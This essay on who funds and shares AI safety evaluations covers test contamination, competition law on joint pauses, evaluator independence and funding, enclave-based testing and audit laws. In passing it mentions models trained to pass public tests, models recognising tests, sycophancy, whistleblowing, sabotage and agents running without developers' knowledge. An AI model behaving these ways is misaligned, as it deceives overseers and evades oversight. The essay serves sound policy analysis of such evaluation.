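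Publishing a test can also make its results less reliable, because a model may have seen the questions in its training data or a company may train its model to pass. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) found evidence of "behavioral impact" in 3 of 20 evaluations after a follow-up analysis. These were mainly external tests with publicly available materials, and Meta thinks this availability may have contributed. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to launch. Song and colleagues want researchers to keep evaluation materials secure and update them so that developers can't game them.

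Petri and Bloom partly avoid this problem by generating new conversations each time. But the seeds are public, and a model could learn to recognise the style. A sensible compromise would be to publish the tools but reserve some seeds for an independent evaluator.

Cynics say that companies publish safety research to look good and to hire people, and some evidence supports them. Anthropic's safety blog ends with an invitation to apply for jobs, its fellowship lets it try out promising researchers, and its first Petri results ranked its own model first. But some of the results were unflattering to Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the study of whistleblowing, which Anthropic considers generally inappropriate for current models, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored lowest. Claude Opus 3 was among the most sycophantic models in the launch results.

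A developer's selfish motive doesn't make a test less useful to the people it protects, but whatever the developer gains reduces what it could claim back from its rivals.

The worry that companies choose convenient topics seems more serious. Most of the posts on Anthropic's blog concern models that deceive, sabotage or hide their aims, and ways to catch them. Anthropic needs to solve these problems to sell its own models. An alignment team runs the blog, so its narrow focus is understandable. Still, if companies mainly publish work they needed anyway, they could publish an enormous amount without filling the most serious gaps, because the market fails most badly where a safety measure does nothing for a company's own products.

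Openness at least lets other people correct the choice of topics. Google DeepMind thought Petri combined too many things and built a narrower tool, and anyone can contribute a seed about a danger that Anthropic overlooked. But outsiders can criticize a tool much more easily than they can provide a team to work on a neglected problem. A developer could let outsiders choose some of the problems it works on, to show that it is doing work that its rivals neglect and not just publishing work it was doing anyway.

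### What competition law allows

Developers sometimes say that competition law forbids them to cooperate on safety. In America the main obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

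The ban applies to agreements, so a developer that publishes a test on its own initiative faces little legal risk. Felstead thinks that testing each other's models and sharing incident reports are also unlikely to cause serious legal trouble, and that courts would probably uphold most such cooperation. The companies would have to avoid exchanging commercial secrets such as prices and release dates. That could be difficult if they gave each other access to unreleased models, which might reveal much about their plans.

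Agreeing to stop is much riskier. Jonas Schuett and Jide Alaga have proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others should pause similar work too. Felstead considers four ways to arrange this.

| How the pause comes about | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause | Considerable, because a court may treat it as a restriction of output |
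| Each developer agrees to follow the same outside auditor | Some, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
| A law requires the pause | None under competition law |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act could cover a good deal of joint research. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to research ventures between competitors. If the companies notify the government in advance, it can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Three developers that contracted to build a set of public tests together, at 30 units each, would probably qualify. A joint pause probably wouldn't, because the law excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

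The uncertainty has grown since December 2024, when the two federal agencies that enforce competition law withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Felstead wants them to issue new guidelines that protect safety research. In the meantime, companies can ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan before they carry it out. Neither step would fully protect companies, because private parties can also sue.

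Competition law is therefore a poor excuse for not publishing research or paying into a shared fund, but a fairly good one for not signing an agreement to slow down. A careful developer can legally take up its rivals' slack by doing all 90 units of a testing programme itself, and it can probably share that work with them. But it runs a serious legal risk if it asks them to slow down too, and slowing down is the contribution that harms a company most when it acts alone.

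### What developers still keep to themselves

Much of what outsiders would need to know is still not public. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from a research centre that grades developers' openness, gave OpenAI zero for disclosing how it acquired the data for its o3 and o4-mini models. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, one respondent confirmed that outside organisations had carried out evaluations but declined to name them. The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in 2025 to share information about risks, but Felstead found very few public details of how that works. Even the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic covered only models already on sale, although it is most useful to find problems before a model goes on sale.

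A duty to take up slack can't apply to most of this. If OpenAI doesn't explain where its data came from, Anthropic can't explain it instead, however much it publishes about its own data. As with the security of model weights, a careful developer can only set an example and press for a law.

Realistic test environments are harder for outsiders to get. Google DeepMind built its sabotage tests from its own internal code, which outsiders can't use. AISI had to modify public code to resemble Anthropic's, and it found that models were much more likely to recognise the test. One of the Google DeepMind researchers thought this was partly because of the imitation code and partly because Claude models are more prone to notice tests. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, an addition to Petri, helps by testing models inside the real coding products of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with the instructions and tools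 that customers' models get, but it can't supply a developer's private code.

A careful developer could supply some of that. It might write a large, convincing imitation of an AI company's code for everyone to use, or let evaluators run supervised tests on its real code. Either would help outsiders test every company's models, including those of rivals that offer nothing similar. This work would take staff time and might reveal a few trade secrets, so defenders of slack-taking could say that the developer owes this help until the burden becomes unreasonable. They couldn't say that it must publish a test that spells out the hardest steps in making a biological weapon, because doing so would endanger the people the duty is supposed to protect. The developer should share such a test only with evaluators who can keep it secure.

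## Whether developers should pay for the evaluators and watchdogs that examine them

If careful developers don't pay for outside evaluators and watchdogs, the work may go undone, because the people it protects are scattered and negligent companies would rather not be examined. But an evaluator paid by the company it examines has a reason to please that company. A published test works equally well whoever paid for it, but an outside evaluation is much less useful if the public can't trust it.

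An evaluator becomes more dependent on a developer that also covers its rivals' shares. Suppose three developers each owe $30 million a year to an organisation that evaluates all of them. If all three pay, the evaluator can lose any one of them and keep most of its staff. If two refuse and the careful developer pays the whole $90 million, the evaluator can't survive without a company it is supposed to criticise. The same $90 million then buys less oversight than it would if all three had paid.

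### Who pays now

METR says it has never accepted funding from an AI company. It relies on donations and on free access to developers' models, including a large supply of tokens, the units in which developers bill for the use of a model. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a funding programme housed at TED, and METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026. METR was once open to gifts from employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding, but it now refuses them.

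The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has a looser funding rule. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 to promote outside audits of AI companies. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using models from six of them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Ordinary employees may donate, and Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that some had. Kahn also reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to fund 14 staff for two years.

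Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, takes the opposite approach and generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company don't work on its evaluation. FAR.AI, another non-profit, also charges market rates where it can. Its *We are committed to transparency* caps income from for-profit AI developers at 10% of the total.

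Governments also pay for some of the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK AI Security Institute's funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at over 100, compared with 21 to 50 people at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo. The American institute has far less money.

FAR.AI says it charges developers "to avoid subsidizing private actors", which is a good argument against METR's policy of refusing their money. If a developer must pay for precautions against the risk it creates, as a quarry must pay for its fence, then it must also pay to have that risk measured. Refusing the money protects METR's independence, but it also means that philanthropists and taxpayers pay for tests that some very rich companies should fund.

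### The complaint that Anthropic's money arrives anyway

In September 2026 Amodei named METR as an example of an evaluator that could work inside AI companies. Bass (2026) replied on X that METR depended financially on Anthropic's success, describing it as "on Anthropic's payroll". Bass's argument relies on the Anthropic shares held by Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Bass puts their value at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about sixteen months earlier.

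The available records don't support that. METR names more than a dozen donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. The list doesn't include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that directs most of Good Ventures' giving. But METR gives no amounts and says there are "many others", so either could have made a smaller gift or given through a pooled fund. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an anonymous newsletter article with some unreliable figures, found a grant of about $1.5 million to METR's predecessor in 2022.

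Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021, funded a 2025 grant to METR. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists it as $120,000 plus $428,000 in matching pledges. That is less than 1% of what METR raised in six months of 2026, so METR could easily do without it.

The complaint fits some other organisations better. Coefficient Giving was an early donor to AVERI and is also a donor to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy, co-founded Coefficient Giving under its earlier name and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced any grants, but it also found nothing that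 would prevent such influence.

The problem is likely to grow. The Next Web cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together have about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away 10% a year would mean $37 billion in annual donations. Most of the money for checking AI companies could soon come from people who got rich from them, and it would shrink if the companies' valuations fell. METR's ban on gifts from employees keeps out some of this money, but a ban on money from everybody with AI shares might leave few donors.

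Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes the complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations including METR, without claiming that anyone there is on a developer's payroll. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Under METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman suggests imagining the same arrangement with BP and Shell in place of the AI companies.

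*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's standard for independence has large gaps. The standard checks whether evaluators currently work for the company, but not whether they recently did or have a job offer pending. It also doesn't require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies.

One reply is that expertise is rare, so the people who can examine an AI company will often have worked at one, just as financial regulators often hire from banks. If so, critics would make a stronger case by pointing to a biased decision than by listing personal connections. This reply is reasonable for staff but less convincing for donors, since a foundation doesn't need technical skill to give money.

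A donor's shares also seem to influence an evaluator less than a contract does. For the shares to affect a report, the donor would have to care about protecting their value, and the evaluator would have to know this and depend on the donor's next grant. Bak-Coleman can accept this and still argue that the public won't trust what it can't see. Requiring evaluators to publish each donor's holdings in the companies they examine would take little effort, and it would have let people check Bass's claim in an afternoon.

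### What evaluators owe for access

METR itself provides better evidence of dependence, though not of financial dependence. In early 2026 it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. The companies shared their best internal models and a good deal of private information, and had no right to approve the public report. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that any company could leave before approving the use of its information, and nobody outside would know. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

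METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced these choices. So an evaluator that takes no money can still be lenient, because a company can refuse to let it back in. Gyges (2026) adds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

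Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for who can review its Risk Reports. Reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead and have reasons to be candid. They shouldn't be teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and their managers also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers see a nearly complete report, have 30 days to comment publicly, and may criticise anything as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

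These are good rules, and the one about housemates is stricter than many professions would think necessary. But Anthropic must follow them only if its report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits something important, or if the Trust asks for a review. So far it has done more than required. METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's reports, including two on the August 2026 report.

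In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. METR clearly meets the financial test, but whether it meets the operational one is less clear, since it uses companies' free tokens for its research and engineering. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

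Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is a more awkward case than METR. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. It may own no shares in Anthropic, but it plainly has a "financial interest" if the term includes a large business that relies on Anthropic's products. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

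### What happened when factories and borrowers paid

The best evidence on whether this matters comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants had to have a yearly environmental audit from a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

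- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Other engineers went back and repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, presumably because they could no longer buy a clean report and the regulator could punish them for a bad one.

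This is strong evidence that audits can be close to worthless when the audited firm hires the auditor. But the researchers made all four changes together, so the study doesn't show that the source of the fee was the main problem. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much. If so, the reform would be harder to apply to AI, because two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model would sabotage its developer, whereas an engineer can measure a chimney again.

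Credit ratings give cleaner evidence on whether it matters who pays. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged companies for rating their bonds, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until it switched to charging companies in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. Before the switch, Moody's ratings were higher on average. Afterwards the difference disappeared because Standard & Poor's ratings had risen for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit.

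The consequences can be serious. The American commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of that, so fees can't be the only cause.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. The Accenture arrangement raises a similar concern because the evaluator also has other business with the company it examines.

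### Five ways to pay

The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sees the results | Can rivals free-ride? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | The developer under examination | That developer | Whoever the contract allows | Yes, by not hiring anyone |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Developers that join, and perhaps donors | The fund | Whoever the fund's rules allow | Yes, by not joining |
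| Developer pays but can't select | The developer under examination | An independent body | Whoever that body's rules allow | Yes, unless the law requires an audit |
| Levy | Every developer above some size | The body that collects the levy | That body, and the public if it publishes | No, if the levy is compulsory |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | The government | The government, and the public if it publishes | All developers can leave the cost to taxpayers |

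**Direct payment** is the quickest to arrange. A company and an evaluator sign a contract, which also determines what the evaluator may publish. The company can hire another evaluator the next year, so the evaluator has an incentive to please it even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Apollo's rules limit the harm from this incentive but can't remove it. A cap like FAR.AI's does more, because an evaluator that gets at most a tenth of its income from developers can afford to lose one as a client.

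A pooled fund puts an intermediary between the company and the evaluator. In Koivula and Tlaie's version, each leading company would contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their July 2025 estimate. An independent non-profit would decide which evaluators qualify, assign them to companies, pay them, and rotate them after a set period. It would also protect evaluators who report interference. The Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund.

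These are small sums for the companies. If spent evenly, Anthropic's $1 billion for the Accenture programme would be $200 million a year, four times the top of Koivula and Tlaie's range. But nothing would make a rival join the fund, and if the careful developer covered the shortfall, the fund would create the same dependence on that developer that it was supposed to prevent.

The fund could reduce its dependence on one company in two ways, both imperfect. It could refuse to take more than a third of its income from any one company. To use the careful developer's $30 million, it would then need $60 million from other companies, governments or donors, so the cap would work like the matching offers that economists study. If nobody else paid, the money would sit unused and the public would go without evaluations. Alternatively, the careful developer could give several years' money at once, with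 no power to take it back and no seat on the board. The fund would still owe its existence to one company, but that company couldn't threaten to stop funding it until the money ran low.

Brundage suggests **letting developers pay for auditors but not select them**. An independent body would keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each company and send the company the bill. An auditor couldn't win repeat business by being lenient, because the company wouldn't control the next assignment. The body would also need to set the fee, or a company could reward leniency with higher pay. Of the five options, this is the closest to the Gujarat reform. It is also fair, since the company that creates the risk pays to have it measured.

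**A levy** suits work that isn't about any one company, such as developing better tests or training evaluators. If the three developers that earned 60%, 30% and 10% of their industry's revenue made $100 billion between them, a levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $60 million, $30 million and $10 million from them, or $100 million in total. Their contributions would no longer depend on generosity. The careful developer might still complain that it pays most of the levy while causing little of the risk, but it would have to pay once a legislature had rejected that argument.

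**Public funding** makes evaluators independent of the companies but not of politicians, who may want those companies to invest in their country. A government can also cut the budget after an election. Brundage and colleagues found that government institutes rarely publish much about their evaluations, though the British one publishes more than most. Taxpayers also pay to evaluate risks that companies create, unless the government recovers the cost through a levy.

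Brundage and colleagues also consider having insurers pay for audits. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it wants an accurate audit. Two of the paper's many co-authors work for an AI insurer. But insurers care about the losses they cover, and a catastrophe could do far more damage than any policy covers. They recommend none of these models because there is so little evidence about how they would work for AI. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that taking the choice of auditor away from the company matters more than finding a payer with no connection to the company.

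### An exam the company can't read

A company can influence its evaluation through the test questions as well as through money and access. If an evaluator sends its questions to a model through the developer's ordinary service, the developer can read them and train the next model to answer them well. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but developers almost never hand over the weights it would need.

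In August 2026 AVERI and Google reported a way round this, which MINT Research describes in detail. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, on unused questions from a safety test run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. It worked roughly as follows:

1. The two sides agreed in advance on the code that would run and on who would receive the results.
2. Google's encrypted model weights and AVERI's encrypted questions went into a *secure enclave*, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even its owner can't read.
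3. The hardware produced a signed record of which code was running, so that neither side could secretly substitute another program.
4. The model answered the questions inside the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

Some of the code on each side contained trade secrets, so the designers let each party hide small pieces of code, provided those pieces could call only approved functions with no network access. An evaluator could then accept code it couldn't read, knowing that the code couldn't send the questions out.

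The pilot didn't fully meet that standard. Google kept some proprietary code that nobody outside could inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Google's services also helped sign and check the record of what was running, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The technical report puts the computing overhead at under 5%. Legal work and code review took far more effort, but that should matter less once companies have standard contracts.

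AVERI took no payment for the work. It gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for the model. That was reasonable for a trial of the method, but it shows that even when a company can't see the test, it may still be the only one to receive the results.

### Whether evaluation mainly helps the companies

Some critics would prefer that careful developers and donors not fund this work. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators use charitable and public money to test companies' products for free and get almost nothing in return. Its author knows of no model that a company had to delay or withhold because of an outside evaluation. METR's chief executive once said in an interview that METR's early work, done under confidentiality agreements,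 wasn't "meaningful oversight".

The essay also objects that evaluation reverses the burden of proof. When experts warn that a technology might kill everyone, its makers should have to show that it won't, but evaluators let development go ahead until somebody demonstrates a danger. The essay adds that evaluators have drawn money and attention away from campaigns for laws to restrain the companies.

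Readers replied that such laws exist, in the European Union, California and New York among other places, and that evaluators helped pass some of them. Legislators also find it easier to require outside testing when people can already do it. One reader compared this to drug regulation in the United States, where manufacturers did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962, decades after weaker rules had created an agency that could enforce the requirement.

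The objection about the burden of proof is right about voluntary evaluation, but it isn't a reason to have fewer evaluators. If developers had to prove their models safe, somebody independent would have to check the proof. Evaluation may displace campaigning, because they share donors, but the essay gives no figures for this. The complaint about free testing seems the strongest of the three, and charging the companies would answer it.

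The critique also limits how much credit a careful developer can claim for its spending. A favorable report from a respected evaluator reassures customers and legislators. If the evaluator cannot stop a release and the company can redact the report, some of the money is closer to advertising than to a safety good.

### What a legal duty changes

A careful developer can't make up for a rival that refuses evaluation, however much it is willing to pay. To evaluate the rival, METR needs access to its models, records and staff, which only the rival can grant or the law can require.

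Illinois has such a law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers of the most capable models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. If three companies are above the threshold and an audit costs $10 million, a careful developer might today pay for its own while the other two pay nothing, leaving a $20 million shortfall that it cannot make up. From 2028, each would have to pay $10 million, and the state could pursue any that didn't. Because each company pays for its own audit, nobody has to decide whether fair shares should depend on revenue or risk.

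A company with $499 million in revenue has no obligations under the law, even if its model is as dangerous as a larger company's. The audits check compliance, so they are better suited to finding broken rules than to judging whether the rules make a model safe. Because each developer commissions its own audit, the law risks repeating the system that failed in Gujarat. Anthropic's leaked federal bill would have overridden the law altogether.

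Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must have independent evaluators examine models that could pose systemic risks, and give those evaluators free access and enough information and time. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. By January 2026, most large developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

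Signatories are excused from outside evaluation if they can't find a qualified evaluator, which could be a large exception. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on evaluating the safety of the most capable models. METR says that hiring is its main constraint and that it has to compete with AI companies' rapidly rising pay. Even a careful developer adds to the shortage of outside evaluators when it hires one of these people.

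Anthropic explains that its external review is experimental because no well-established organisations do this kind of work. Williams and Freund of GovAI point out that Anthropic could help to create them. It could pay to train evaluators who will work for somebody else, or give a new body its starting capital and then give up control, much as it handed Petri to Meridian Labs. Start-up money creates less dependence than a yearly fee because the evaluator already has it by the time it needs to criticise the donor.

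A developer could also ask Illinois to amend SB 315 before 2028 so that the state, or a body it appoints, assigns the auditors. The developer would still pay for the same audit. Anthropic has said it shouldn't be paying its evaluators directly, so it would find this amendment hard to oppose.
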